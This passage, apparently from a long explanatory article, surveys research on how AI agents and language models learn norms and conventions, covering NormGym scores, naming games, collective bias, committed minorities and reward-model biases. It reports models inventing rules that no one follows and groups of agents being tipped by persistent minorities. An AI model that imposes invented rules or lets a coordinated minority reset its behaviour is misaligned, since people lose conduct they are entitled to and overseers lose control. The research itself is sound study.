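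Groups of these agents were better at settling on one colour than groups of ordinary reinforcement learners. They also earned more, even after subtracting the penalties for being zapped. They did not zap less, so the gain must have come from how they used their zaps. The classifier helped in the same way in the second game, where agents had to agree on which of two kinds of pollution to clean up.

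Chance early in training could decide which colour the group adopted. If the agents happened to plant blue and punish those who didn't plant at all, the group could settle on blue, even though none of them preferred it. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that in some games their agents might adopt only harmful or deeply unfair norms.

They also had to stop the classifier from learning after a fixed time, because when it kept learning in the pollution game, the group's reward rose early and then collapsed. They could not establish why. One possible cause is that once punishment has eliminated a behaviour, the classifier gets no more examples of anyone punishing it and may stop classifying it as wrong. A robot in a room where everyone queues might have the same problem, because it would get no examples of people being punished for jumping the queue.

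### Rules without sanctions

In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024), the learner infers norms from conduct, without sanctions. It assumes that everyone else pursues their own interests while following a shared set of norms. When someone passes up an apple they could easily have taken, the learner treats this as evidence of a rule against taking it.

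The setting is a simulated orchard by a river, where apples regrow more slowly as the water gets dirtier. Three experienced agents follow five norms. One, for example, forbids taking apples from another agent's territory, and another requires cleaners to clean the river when it is more than 30 per cent polluted. A newcomer watches them for 300 steps and weighs 68 candidate norms, updating each one separately:

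P_new(v) ∝ π(a | h, v) × P_old(v)

Here v is a candidate norm, a is what the other agents just did, h is what has happened so far, and π is the probability of those actions if v were in force. To calculate π, the learner works out what would be worth doing in the other agents' position, with and without the norm. This planning produces the kind of figures that we assumed in the red-door example (80 and 10 per cent).

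The newcomer learned most of the five norms within 300 steps, while earlier methods that learned from sanctions by trial and error needed millions. It also learned many rules that nobody was following. By the end it had found 83 per cent of the real norms, but only 32 per cent of the rules it held with at least 95 per cent confidence were real. With just one norm in force, that share was 6 per cent.

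Some of the surplus rules were looser or stricter versions of real ones, and others came from coincidence. Because the cleaners did their job, the newcomer never saw anyone move about while the river was more than 55 per cent polluted, and it concluded that moving then was forbidden. It also underestimated a real rule, the farmers' duty to pay their cleaners in apples. Farmers had to run after the cleaners to pay them and often failed. The newcomer could not tell whether they were failing to fulfil a duty or had no duty at all, so it gave the rule a probability of only about 0.4.

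In another experiment, agents died and inexperienced ones replaced them. A ban on picking too many apples survived even when each agent lived for only 50 steps. Duties specific to one role, such as cleaning, could disappear even with lifespans of 600 steps, partly because a young cleaner had only one older cleaner to watch.

Finally, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan put three novice agents together with no established norms. The agents tried out tentative rules, took each other's compliance as evidence and ended up agreeing on several, many of them pointless. Conventions, too, can arise without sanctions. The agents had a built-in aversion to breaking any rule they believed in, which can keep inefficient or even harmful norms going. Neither this design nor Vinitsky's checks whether a norm benefits anyone before the agents adopt it.

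Seemingly pointless norms can be useful, though. In *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018) distinguish important rules, such as speed limits, from "silly rules", which bring nobody a direct material benefit. They show that if silly rules impose no burden, groups with more of them achieve higher payoffs. A plausible reason is that such rules give members many easy chances to learn whether their neighbours enforce rules at all.

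Köster, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement and compliance behaviors*, studied a foraging game in which some berries were poisonous, but the harm came so late that agents had trouble connecting it with what they had eaten. A taboo on the poisonous berries helped because punishment was a clearer signal. When a second taboo covered a harmless berry, agents learned to punish and comply faster and more reliably, and their results improved in the middle stages of learning. A machine that dismissed every rule without an obvious purpose would therefore misread many communities, and might miss how they sustain their useful rules.

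### NormGym

Language models are trained on text about queues and table manners, so a correct answer about queueing doesn't show that they can learn a new norm. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests models on 50 arbitrary norms that they could not have learned beforehand. The model controls a newcomer in a small grid world, such as a café, shared with five to nine scripted agents. It has two goals, for example, to reach the counter and then leave. Whenever an agent breaks the hidden norm, a red cross appears on that agent for one step.

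The newcomer has 200 steps to learn the norm. At each step, the model chooses a move and writes down what it thinks the norm is. After the last step, it plays new episodes using its final written belief, which it can't revise. The researchers designed these episodes so that the shortest route always breaks the norm. "Joint success" means reaching both goals without ever breaking the norm.

The table gives joint success in new episodes in the familiar café, in per cent.

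| Kind of norm | Example | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Leave only by the left door | 69.4 | 69.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Procedure | Move only on even-numbered turns | 48.5 | 45.5 | 84.8 | 100.0 |
| Coordination | Queue in a zigzag | 66.7 | 20.8 | 91.7 | 88.0 |
| Allocation | Sit in the area for your shirt colour | 30.3 | 48.5 | 84.8 | 67.0 |
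| All | | 55.3 | 44.0 | 90.7 | 88.0 |

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored highest, at 55.3 per cent, and still scored 51.3 per cent in places it had not seen before. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 44.0 per cent and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 24.0 per cent, while four small open models got no higher than 3.3 per cent. Most failures came from not knowing the norm, since GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 90.7 per cent of the time when the researchers gave it the rule.

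The human figure of 88.0 per cent is weak evidence of how ordinary people compare. Fifty participants tried two norms each, from a set of 25, and Li and colleagues counted only the best performance on each norm because they wanted to check that people could solve the tasks. The average person may well have done worse.

The models' written beliefs improved mainly during the first 50 steps and then levelled off, even though breaches continued. They improved most after the model's own breaches, less after other agents' breaches, and hardly at all after the model watched agents comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote that agents must keep more than six squares away from members of other groups. Between steps 40 and 96, other agents made 173 moves that contradicted this without being penalized, but the model changed its belief only when its own move drew a penalty.

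In NormGym every breach draws a penalty, so a single unpunished move was enough to refute that belief. Even if only one breach in twenty had been penalized, the chance of 173 breaches all going unpunished would have been about 1 in 7,000.

The set-up may exaggerate how much models neglect other agents. Sanctions on the newcomer appeared in the text prompt, whereas sanctions on others appeared as a cross in the picture. The model's memory also covered only the last ten steps and up to five earlier sanctions. But at that rate, any ten steps would have included about 30 contradicting moves, so memory alone does not explain the mistake. Most people who did the task reported relying on watching others, or relying equally on others' breaches and their own.

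Models also invented rules. In Opus 5's final beliefs, 43 per cent of the separate rules had no basis in the norm or the instructions. For one queueing norm, it described the queue correctly but invented an exit route and several no-go areas. However, simple imitation does not seem to explain the models' successes. The researchers retested GPT-5.6 Sol on eight norms where it had been perfect, this time giving all the other agents an irrelevant habit, such as pausing after every move. The model remained perfect on six of the eight norms.

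Conventional reinforcement learners learned very little from penalties alone. Li and colleagues trained them for a million steps on each norm. Without penalties, the learners reached their goals almost every time in the café but usually broke the norm on the way. With penalties for breaches and collisions, they stood still for more than half their steps, and joint success (reaching the goal without breaking the norm) was still only 8.0 or 12.7 per cent, depending on the design.

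The team also fine-tuned (further trained) a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 norms and tested it on 17 others of the same kinds. Training it both to choose permissible moves and to judge whether another agent's move broke the norm worked best, raising joint success on the new norms from 0 to 13.7 per cent. Training on judgement alone raised the accuracy of its judgements from 53.4 to 79.9 per cent but left joint success at zero. Watching others did little to change the model's beliefs in any version. A larger model might gain more from such training, but the researchers did not test this.

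*SCENE* (Jacniacki and Bilski, 2026) reports somewhat better results from simulated group chats. In one scenario, friends answer bad exam results with dark jokes, and a newcomer who offers sympathy gets a cool reception. Across 1,000 chats per model, Claude Opus 4.7 backed down after 84.3 per cent of sanctions and Gemini 3.1 Pro after 79.7 per cent, compared with 57.6 to 71.9 per cent for four open models. The more examples of the norm Opus 4.7 and Gemini had seen before first breaking it, the less they broke it afterwards (correlations of −0.33 and −0.24). The open models showed no such pattern.

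These correlations are modest, and a model may already have learned from its training text that some friends joke about bad news, though it could not have learned there that a café requires people to move on even-numbered turns. The models' existing habits also interfered. On average, they followed a norm of informal address 99 per cent of the time but a norm of formal address only 64 per cent of the time. They responded less often to mockery than to open criticism, which is a problem when they have to learn norms from teasing.

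### Should machines follow local norms?

Matthias Scheutz, who works on human-robot interaction, argues in Tufts Now's *Building in Guardrails on Robots and AI* (2024) that norms are the right target and that the problem usually called value alignment should be called "norm alignment". One practical advantage is that people's conduct and complaints are easier to observe than their values. Critics reply that a system can follow a norm and still behave badly.

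The most obvious objection is that norms can be unjust. A reception robot that learned to ask visitors to uncover their faces would offend women who cover theirs for religious reasons, no matter how many other visitors were happy to comply. A norm may also lack majority support, because people may follow it while disapproving of it, as many of the caregivers who punished their children did. A robot that follows such a norm then appears to support it too.

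Taylor Olson, Forbus's co-author, argues that a norm learner needs moral guard rails because without them it behaves ethically only if it happens to learn from ethical people. This addresses the worst cases but leaves open who sets the guard rails. A company that imposes its own morals on every community could be accused of paternalism.

An agent can know a norm without obeying it. The orchard agents represent the penalty for breaking a norm separately from the probability that the norm exists, so designers could set the penalty to zero for a rule they consider unjust. The robot would still expect people to take offence, and could explain itself or call a member of staff.

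Norms also go out of date. Many Europeans stopped shaking hands within weeks in 2020, but a Bayesian learner that treats norms as fixed gives old evidence full weight. With the figures from the red-door example, a robot that had seen 20 scoldings would need to see about 96 unsanctioned entries to return to its initial belief. Designers can give old observations less weight, but then the robot may mistake a few rude visitors for a change in the norm. No setting avoids both mistakes, because the first people to abandon a norm look just like people breaking it.

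Machines can also influence the norms of the people around them. If the robot always avoids the red door, new residents may conclude that they should too. People who get used to giving a voice assistant curt orders may become curter with each other. A robot that ignored norms would also influence people, so this is hardly a reason to prefer one. But this influence does suggest that robots should not count each other's conduct as evidence of what people want.

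The objection most relevant to learning is that a rule's wording can miss its purpose. Arnold and Scheutz (2023), in *Understanding the spirit of a norm*, recall a delivery robot in Pittsburgh that stopped at a crossing and blocked the dropped kerb that a wheelchair user needed. "Wait for the light" and "wait for the light, but not in anyone's way" predict the same behaviour until a wheelchair arrives, so a learner can't tell them apart from earlier observations. If the better rule is not among the candidates, no amount of evidence will lead the learner to it. Sanctions alone do not solve this, because a scolding may not reveal why someone objected.

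Arnold and Scheutz want to combine learning from data with common-sense reasoning about what a norm is for. They respond to the broader criticism by pointing out that efforts to change norms often rely on other norms, and that bad actors can exploit a machine without norms just as easily as one with them. They add that people will judge a robot by their own norms as soon as they encounter it. These are good reasons to teach machines what the local norms are, but weaker reasons to have them obey every norm they find.

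A machine that makes little use of what people do among themselves has to rely on corrections aimed at itself, so what it learns depends on who happens to correct it. In the common room, one irritable resident could teach such a robot to avoid the red door, even if forty others had walked through it that morning. This is an inference, since none of these experiments varied who did the correcting, but one result is consistent with it. When Vinitsky and colleagues let agents learn only from sanctions they had seen for themselves, the agents did better than ordinary learners but worse than with the shared record.

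## Forming conventions through repeated coordination

No one has to enforce a convention like "the ship," because the wrong word doesn't work. If people keep the words that worked last time and drop the ones that didn't, a whole group can settle on one name without planning to.

### The naming game

Researchers study this process with the naming game. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) describes the classic version, which repeatedly pairs two players at random, one as speaker and one as listener. The speaker picks a random word from memory, or invents one if the memory is empty. If the listener already knows the word, both players forget every other word. If not, the listener adds it to memory.

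Suppose three residents and the robot don't yet have a name for the glazed room. The table gives each player's memory after every round.

| Round | Speaker and listener | Word | Ada | Ben | Cora | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ada to Ben | ship (invented) | ship | ship | – | – |
| 2 | Cora to robot | conservatory (invented) | ship | ship | conservatory | conservatory |
| 3 | Ben to Cora | ship | ship | ship | conservatory, ship | conservatory |
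| 4 | Robot to Ada | conservatory | ship, conservatory | ship | conservatory, ship | conservatory |
| 5 | Cora to Ada | ship | ship | ship | ship | conservatory |
| 6 | Ben to robot | ship | ship | ship | ship | conservatory, ship |
| 7 | Ada to robot | ship | ship | ship | ship | ship |

After round 4, three of the four players knew "ship" and three knew "conservatory". In round 5 Cora knew both and happened to say "ship". If she had said "conservatory", three players would have been left with only that name, and the group would probably have settled on it. The players also coordinated without the common knowledge that Lewis required of a convention, since none of them knew which names the others remembered.

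### Self-play and the wrong side of the road

A machine can also learn a convention before it interacts with people, through self-play, which means practising with other learners trained alongside it. This works very well for Go, because in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a fully trained strategy is also safe against unfamiliar opponents. Driving is different because keeping left and keeping right are equally good solutions, so an agent that has practised only among drivers who keep left will crash among drivers who keep right.

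Lerer and Peysakhovich (2019), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, trained ten simulated drivers on a grid, who gained 1 point for reaching a goal and lost 5 for hitting each other. Across 20 training runs, some groups learned to keep left and others to keep right. A driver who was moved into a group with the other convention scored lower.

The remedy was to add a few observations of the group that the agent would later join. The agent still practises by self-play, but training now maximises

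expected reward + λ × Σ ln π(a | s)

The sum covers the observed cases in which a member of the group took action a in situation s. π(a | s) is the probability that the agent's policy gives to that action, and λ sets how much the observations count. Twenty observations, two for each driver, were enough to get the agent onto the group's side of the road. The agent did not learn to drive when it only imitated those 20 actions, without self-play. Self-play taught it to drive, so the observations only had to settle which of two conventions it followed.

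In another of the paper's games, a speaker had to direct a listener to one of three landmarks using one of 20 symbols. That allows 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 private codes, and agents from pairs that had trained separately could not understand each other.

Agents trained by self-play can also settle on a convention that leaves all of them worse off than another would. In a hunting game, two agents got 5 points each for catching a stag together, nothing for trying alone, and 1 point for picking a plant. Agents trained by self-play never learned to hunt together, because hunting earns no points until the partner has learned it too. After observing hunters, they often learned to hunt together.

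The groups in these experiments consisted of other simulated agents that all followed one stable convention, whereas people are less uniform. The makeup of the sample also matters a great deal because so few observations decide the outcome. Twenty observations of eccentric drivers would presumably influence the agent as strongly as twenty observations of typical ones.

### Describing tangrams to GPT-5

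Language models learn established words like "kettle" and "Tuesday" from text, but partners in a conversation also invent names for things that have none. Psychologists study this with tangrams, ambiguous figures made of simple geometric shapes. One partner describes a figure and the other has to pick it out of a set. Human pairs typically start with a description like "the one that looks like an ice skater leaning left" and eventually shorten it to "ice skater".

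In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) had pairs play 50 rounds, divided into five blocks in which each of ten figures came up once. The partners took turns describing the figures, and both learned after every round whether the guess was right. Each pair was two people, two copies of OpenAI's GPT-5, or one of each. The experimenters did not tell participants which kind of partner they had.

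Word overlap in the table is the number of words shared by two successive descriptions of a figure, divided by the number of distinct words used across the two. For example, "ice skater leaning left" followed by "ice skater" would score 2/4, or 0.5.

| Pair | Correct guesses, first to last block | Words per description | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% to 93% | 20 to 6 | 0.23 to 0.43 |
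| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% to 99% | 58 to 56 | about twice the human pairs' by the end |
| Person and GPT-5 | 54% to about 70% | down to about 30 | 0.23 to 0.30 |

The GPT-5 pairs formed conventions, since they made many mistakes at first and soon made almost none. However, they didn't shorten those conventions. Every extra word takes a person effort, but nothing in the game penalized GPT-5 for using more words.

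The mixed pairs' results are harder to explain, as each partner did well with its own kind. One reason may be that people and GPT-5 described the figures differently. People mostly used analogies (68 per cent of descriptions in human pairs, against 5 per cent in GPT-5 pairs), while GPT-5 listed triangles and angles. GPT-5 also often failed to adopt short nicknames that people proposed. A more basic problem was that when GPT-5 spoke to a person, it showed no significant tendency to reuse more of a description if it had worked the last time. Speakers in every other combination did this. The mixed pairs therefore lacked half of the mechanism that drives the naming game.

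In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues instructed GPT-5 to use analogies, keep its descriptions very short and shorten them further as the game went on. Messages were about as short as in human pairs, 53 per cent of the descriptions were analogies, and successful descriptions were more likely to be reused. Participants rated this partner as more helpful and adaptable, and 59 per cent took it for a person. But accuracy rose only slightly and remained far below that of human pairs, and word overlap was also lower than in human pairs.

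Jones and colleagues suspect that partners need compatible ways of seeing the figures before they can form a convention, and that two copies of GPT-5 have these from the start. If a person sees a kneeling monk where GPT-5 sees a rabbit, a shorter message won't help. This explanation fits the results, but the experiments did not measure how either partner saw the figures. The success of the GPT-5 pairs also may not generalize. Jones and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Zeng and colleagues in which pairs of models describing baskets became less accurate over time, although in that study one partner did all the describing.

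### Rewarding short descriptions that work

Training can have a larger effect than prompting. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google, to describe pictures to a listener. In simulated games, the model produced four descriptions of the same picture, and a second model tried to identify the picture from each one. The researchers ranked the shortest description that led to a correct guess above every longer one and every one that failed.

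Suppose the four descriptions are "kneeling figure with a diamond head and a triangle tail", "kneeling figure with a tail", "kneeling with tail" and "kneeling", and only the last leads to a wrong guess. "Kneeling with tail" is then preferred to the other three, and none of these preferences come from people. Training raises its probability relative to the others, much as in the preference method that Jin and colleagues used on chat logs.

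Human listeners then played with the trained model. Over a game with tangrams, its messages became 29 per cent shorter and success rose by 27 per cent. With photographs, messages became 41 per cent shorter and success rose by about 15 per cent. A model rewarded only for success gave accurate descriptions, but they grew 7 per cent longer over the game. When the model was rewarded only for brevity, a simulated listener looking at photographs did hardly better than chance.

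These results don't show that this training solved the problem that prompting couldn't. The percentages measure improvement from the start of each game, so they can't be compared with the 93 per cent that human pairs reached. The game was also easier, with four pictures instead of ten. The model always described and the person always guessed, so the model never had to understand a nickname that a person had made up.

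One detail supports Jones's explanation. Before the training, the model could not produce distinct descriptions of different tangrams, so Vaduguru and colleagues first adapted its vision component with descriptions that people had written. The model had therefore learned something about how people see these figures before it learned to describe them briefly. The researchers also warn that brevity can mislead, since a model rewarded for persuading a customer in few words might leave out the product's flaws.

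### Agreement among language models

Conventions can also form among many language-model agents that interact only in pairs. Flint Ashery and colleagues ran a version of the naming game with groups of 24 agents, all based on the same model. In each interaction, two agents each chose one of ten letters at the same time. Both gained 100 points if they matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The prompt contained the agent's last five interactions and its score, but did not mention a group. Agents earned points only for matching their current partner.

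Three of the four models tested reached a shared convention by about round 15, while the oldest, Llama 2, took longer. (In the same research group's later papers, a round has as many pairings as there are agents. By that definition, 15 rounds would be about 360 pairings.) Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement, as did groups choosing from all 26 letters.

Some letters became the convention far more often than others, even though all were equally useful. When the only choices were Q and M, a Llama 3.1 agent with an empty memory picked M 50.8 per cent of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. Yet all 40 groups settled on M. This is collective bias, a preference that appears in a group's results but not in its members' first choices.

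The bias appeared once agents had a history. An agent that played M and met a Q, then switched to Q and met an M, had failed twice and seen each letter once. In this position Llama 3.1 chose M 84.8 per cent of the time. With the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45.1 per cent of the time, whereas an unbiased agent would have produced the same figure in both cases. By the third interaction the overall probability of M had risen to 56.3 per cent. Agents then met M more often, succeeded with it more often and kept choosing it.

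This is harmless when the options are letters. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, instead used pairs of socially loaded words, such as "her" and "his". They extracted each model's choice probabilities for every possible memory, which let them simulate far larger groups. Interaction sometimes amplified a preference that single agents already had, sometimes created one where they had none, and could also reverse one. A single Llama agent favoured "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay". Groups of GPT-4o agents usually agreed on "his" and groups of Microsoft's Phi-4 agents on "her", although single agents of both models started with nearly the same preference.

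Larger groups were more predictable. With the words "African" and "White", the share of GPT-4o groups that chose "African" rose from 63 per cent in small groups to 100 per cent in the largest. The reason is that chance averages out. If x_k is the share of agents with memory k, then in a very large group

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j)

P_k(i, j) is the probability that an agent with memory i will have memory k after meeting an agent with memory j. This equation is deterministic, so the same model starting with empty memories always reaches the same outcome. A developer who tests only one or a few agents can therefore miss a bias that would appear every time in a large deployment.

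The winning word may not be a convention at all. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) proposes that a regularity should count as a norm only if, among other things, similar groups can end up with different ones. A stable alternative does not satisfy this condition if no group ever reaches it. By this standard, the words chosen by the largest groups would not count as norms. Lewis's definition is more lenient, since it requires only that everyone would be just as willing to follow the alternative if the others did. His definition seems better for explaining why an agent goes along with the group, but the stricter test is more useful for determining whether the choice of word came from the group or from the model's training.

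Mixing models in a group adds another source of bias. *Who Is the Influencer? (2026)* reports naming games across seven model families in which the stronger model's convention took over. Larger models held more firmly to the majority convention in their memory. The winning word may therefore depend on which company's model is larger, with no input from the people who have to use it.

### Did the models already know the game?

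Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, made two objections to the experiment with 24 agents. The program contained a rule that cut an agent's options down to the last word that had matched, which in their view made agreement trivial. They also argued that the models' training data covered coordination games, so the models might be reproducing the known result. They showed the game's rules to 14 models, ten times each, and asked what the game resembled. Most identified a coordination game and the best move after a success, which is to repeat it, but fewer predicted that everyone would converge.

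In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues wrote that the pruning rule is a standard part of the naming game. They argued that it explains only how a pair agrees, and that the question is how pairs that have agreed on different words come to share one. To address the leakage claim, they asked the models whether they were facing one opponent or a population, and every answer was one opponent. An agent that followed the textbook advice for that situation would keep using its first successful word. Different pairs would then settle on different words, and the group would never agree. Training data about coordination games also wouldn't explain why one model prefers M and another does not.

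The reply's argument from collective bias is convincing, because nobody had described that bias in print for the models to copy. Its argument from committed minorities is less convincing. It treats their success as evidence that the models were not following a memorised script, but an agent that had only learned from textbooks to match its recent partners would also give way to a persistent minority. The pruning objection seems weak, because Llama 3.1 repeated a successful letter about 99 per cent of the time when it was free to choose either letter.

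*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) later examined the dispute using twelve open models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. Ten of them formed conventions in the naming game. Six did so as early as the test could detect, and in the five of those whose records survived, all of the first 20 pairings matched. These models all chose the first name on the list, which looks like retrieval from memory rather than negotiation.

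But every agent had seen the ten names in the same order. When Bin Tareaf shuffled the list separately for each agent, those five models still agreed, but needed 75 to 129 interactions instead of 50. One other model now agreed in only two runs out of three and took at least 14 times as long as before. Simple programmed players in the classic naming game need about 2,000 interactions. So the agents did negotiate, but they started closer to agreement because copies of one model tend to favour the same names.

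A model's ability to name the experiment when asked did not predict its behavior, which counts against the leakage objection in its original form. Training seems to give models a shared preference for certain names. Flint Ashery and colleagues had already shuffled their lists, but they saw the same effect when they offered the whole alphabet. Single agents overwhelmingly picked A, and so did the groups.

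### Committed minorities

Once a group has agreed on a convention, it is stable as long as every member is willing to adapt, but vulnerable when some are not, as when coordinated users set out to teach a chatbot to be abusive. In the naming game, a committed minority consists of agents that always use the rival name.

Suppose every ordinary agent uses the name it met more often in its last five encounters. If 10 per cent of the group is committed to the rival name, an ordinary agent has about a 0.9 per cent chance of meeting it at least three times in five. Those few converts hardly change what the others encounter, and the rival's share among ordinary agents levels off at around 1 per cent. If 25 per cent is committed, the chance is about 10 per cent. These converts make the rival noticeably more common, so its share among ordinary agents rises to 20 per cent after five more encounters,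 then to 32, 48 and 70 per cent after each further five. The tipping point in this simple model is between 15 and 20 per cent committed.

Real models weigh their memories less evenly, so their tipping points vary. Flint Ashery and colleagues started groups in full agreement on either the name the model tended to favour (the stronger name) or the other one, and counted how many committed agents it took to overturn that agreement.

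| Model | Group size | To overturn the weaker name | To overturn the stronger name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 1 agent (2%) | 6 agents (12.5%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 agents (21%) | 5 agents (21%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | none | 10 agents (42%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 11 agents (46%) | 16 agents (67%) |

Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the weaker name on their own, but overturning the stronger name in Llama 2 groups took two thirds of the agents. These figures are rough because they rest on ten runs per condition, and only three for Llama 3, whose agents also had a shorter memory. In experiments with people, the tipping point was between 21 and 25 per cent of the group.

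Bin Tareaf found similar variation between models. A minority of 20 per cent was enough to overturn the convention in groups of Qwen3-32B and Qwen2.5-14B agents. It took 30 per cent in Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B, and 40 per cent in Qwen3-14B, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-3. Groups of Gemma 2 and Mistral agents kept the convention even against a 40 per cent minority. Model size doesn't explain the order. None of these models is close to the strongest of 2026, whose tipping points remain unknown.

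All these groups were well mixed, so any agent could meet any other. Real agents usually deal with some partners far more than others. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) therefore placed 10,000 simulated agents on networks, using choice probabilities taken from four language models. On the most uneven network, where a few hubs had many contacts, the median tipping point was 16 per cent when the committed agents were placed at random. It rose to 35 per cent when they had the fewest contacts and fell to 3 per cent when they occupied the hubs. For most of the models, groups on networks were easier to tip than well-mixed ones, so thresholds measured in small mixed groups may well overstate how hard groups are to tip.

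## How a rewarded tendency becomes a general habit

The language models in the naming games kept their conventions in the prompt, so they started each new game without them. Habits last longer when they are stored in a model's weights through training, which can also greatly exaggerate the preferences behind them. If raters slightly prefer answers with a certain phrase, the trained model may use it constantly.

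### From a slight preference to a frequent phrase

With the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, training on a reward tries to maximise

average reward − β × Σ π(y) × ln(π(y) / π_ref(y))

Here π and π_ref are again an answer's probabilities under the model in training and the starting model, and β is the strength of the penalty. The sum is zero if nothing has changed and grows as the two models drift apart. The best possible policy by this measure follows a simple rule:

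new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

The ∝ sign means the results still need rescaling to add up to 1. At this optimum, making one answer even more likely would add as much penalty as reward. Direct preference optimisation solves the same rule for the reward and uses the resulting expression as its substitute for the reward.

Suppose a model opens 1 per cent of its answers with "What a thoughtful question", and the reward model scores these answers 0.4 higher than similar answers without the phrase. By the Bradley-Terry formula, this means raters prefer the answer with the phrase 60 per cent of the time. With β = 0.1, the rule multiplies the odds of the phrase by exp(0.4/0.1), or 54.6. The odds rise from 1:99 to 54.6:99, so the phrase opens about 36 per cent of answers. With β = 0.2 it would open only 7 per cent, and with β = 0.05 it would open 97 per cent.

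Training may not reach this optimum, because it stops after a limited number of steps and can reward the phrase only when the model produces it. If the model writes eight answers to each prompt, about 92 per cent of prompts will at first produce no answer containing the phrase. The habit may therefore grow slowly, then speed up as the phrase becomes more common. Training can also push a habit past the optimum, as when Meta's characters used more emojis even though the reward model was never shown any.

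The extra 0.4 may not reflect what raters wanted, either. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on questions with known answers. All five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly than when it carried a hedge such as "I'm not entirely sure". When the correct answer carried the hedge, their accuracy at picking it fell by an average of 22.6 per cent. They also scored answers higher or lower for resembling the style of particular language models. Some newer reward models, whose developers had tried to stop them favouring long answers, penalised length so much that they sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

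### "Delve" and its possible raters

In 2023 and 2024, words such as "delve" and "intricate" became much more common in scientific abstracts. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, worked out which of these words probably came from language models. They compared abstracts from 2020 and 2024 in PubMed, a database of mostly biomedical research, and found about 7,300 words that had become significantly more frequent. They went through these words from the steepest increase down, setting aside any with an obvious explanation, such as "omicron", until they had 50 words with no such explanation.

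They then had ChatGPT-3.5 summarise 10,000 abstracts from 2020 and write new abstracts from the summaries. Of the 50 words, 21 were also more common in ChatGPT's versions than in the originals. One of these, "delves", had risen from 0.21 to 14.38 occurrences per million words in PubMed. "Mash" had increased tenfold, but it dropped off the list because ChatGPT is not known to overuse it.

The 21 words were far rarer in Wikipedia, news text and other likely training material than in ChatGPT's abstracts, so the model was probably not just reproducing its training data. One popular theory was that it had learned "delve" from raters in countries such as Nigeria, where the word might be more common. Juzek and Ward found no variety of English that used the words especially often. But most of their samples contained only about a million words, too few to expect even one "delve" at the rate it appeared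 in PubMed in 2020.

Comparing two models gives better evidence that the habit comes from later training. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), Juzek and Ward gave the first halves of 9,853 abstracts to two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2, from before and after it learned from human preferences. The later version used the verb "underscore" 124.9 times per million words, and the earlier one 4.3 times. The later version had also been through instruction and safety training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the raters.

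Juzek and Ward tested whether people prefer such words by imitating the rating process. Their 2024 attempt, with 201 participants in India, was inconclusive. Participants showed no significant preference overall and tended to reject abstracts that had "delve" in the first sentence, perhaps because they already associated the word with AI. The researchers had also forced ChatGPT to use assigned words, which probably made some of the abstracts worse.

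In 2025 the researchers let the words occur naturally. Llama wrote 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts, and the researchers removed versions that contained notorious words such as "delve" or were an unsuitable length. They scored each remaining version by how many words it contained that the later Llama model used more often, giving more weight to words whose use had increased more steeply. They then chose 30 pairs, each with a high-scoring and a low-scoring version of similar length.

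Technology companies often hire raters in the Global South, so Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people from countries there where English is official or widely used. Nine in ten were from Africa. After careless participants were excluded, 4,039 ratings remained, of which 52.4 per cent favoured the version with more of the words. For pairs containing "nuanced", only 46.6 per cent did.

The main test found the overall preference of 52.4 per cent significant, but it treated all ratings as independent, although each person gave up to 20. A second analysis allowed for differences between people and between pairs, but it tested whether the average preference differed from zero when the relevant comparison was with 50 per cent. Its published figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the result is only 1.5 standard errors above 50 per cent, which is too little to rule out chance.

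Even if the preference is real, the formula suggests that it is rather small to explain the increase. A split of 52.4 to 47.6 corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.1. With β = 0.1, that would make a rare word 2.6 times as common, whereas "underscore" became 29 times as common. β would have to be about 0.03 to produce that increase, and the preference was for abstracts full of these words, not for any single one. Either Meta's penalty was weak, its raters had stronger preferences, or other parts of the training contributed.

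The experiment can't show which, because Meta's raters did not take part and their ratings are not public. Real raters may work faster, earn less than the participants' $15 an hour, and rate other kinds of text. Juzek and Ward suggest that hurried raters may treat certain words as a sign of quality, but they also consider age, dialect and region as explanations. They had no comparison group from richer countries, so the result doesn't show that people in poorer countries like "underscore" more than people in richer ones do.

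### The goblins

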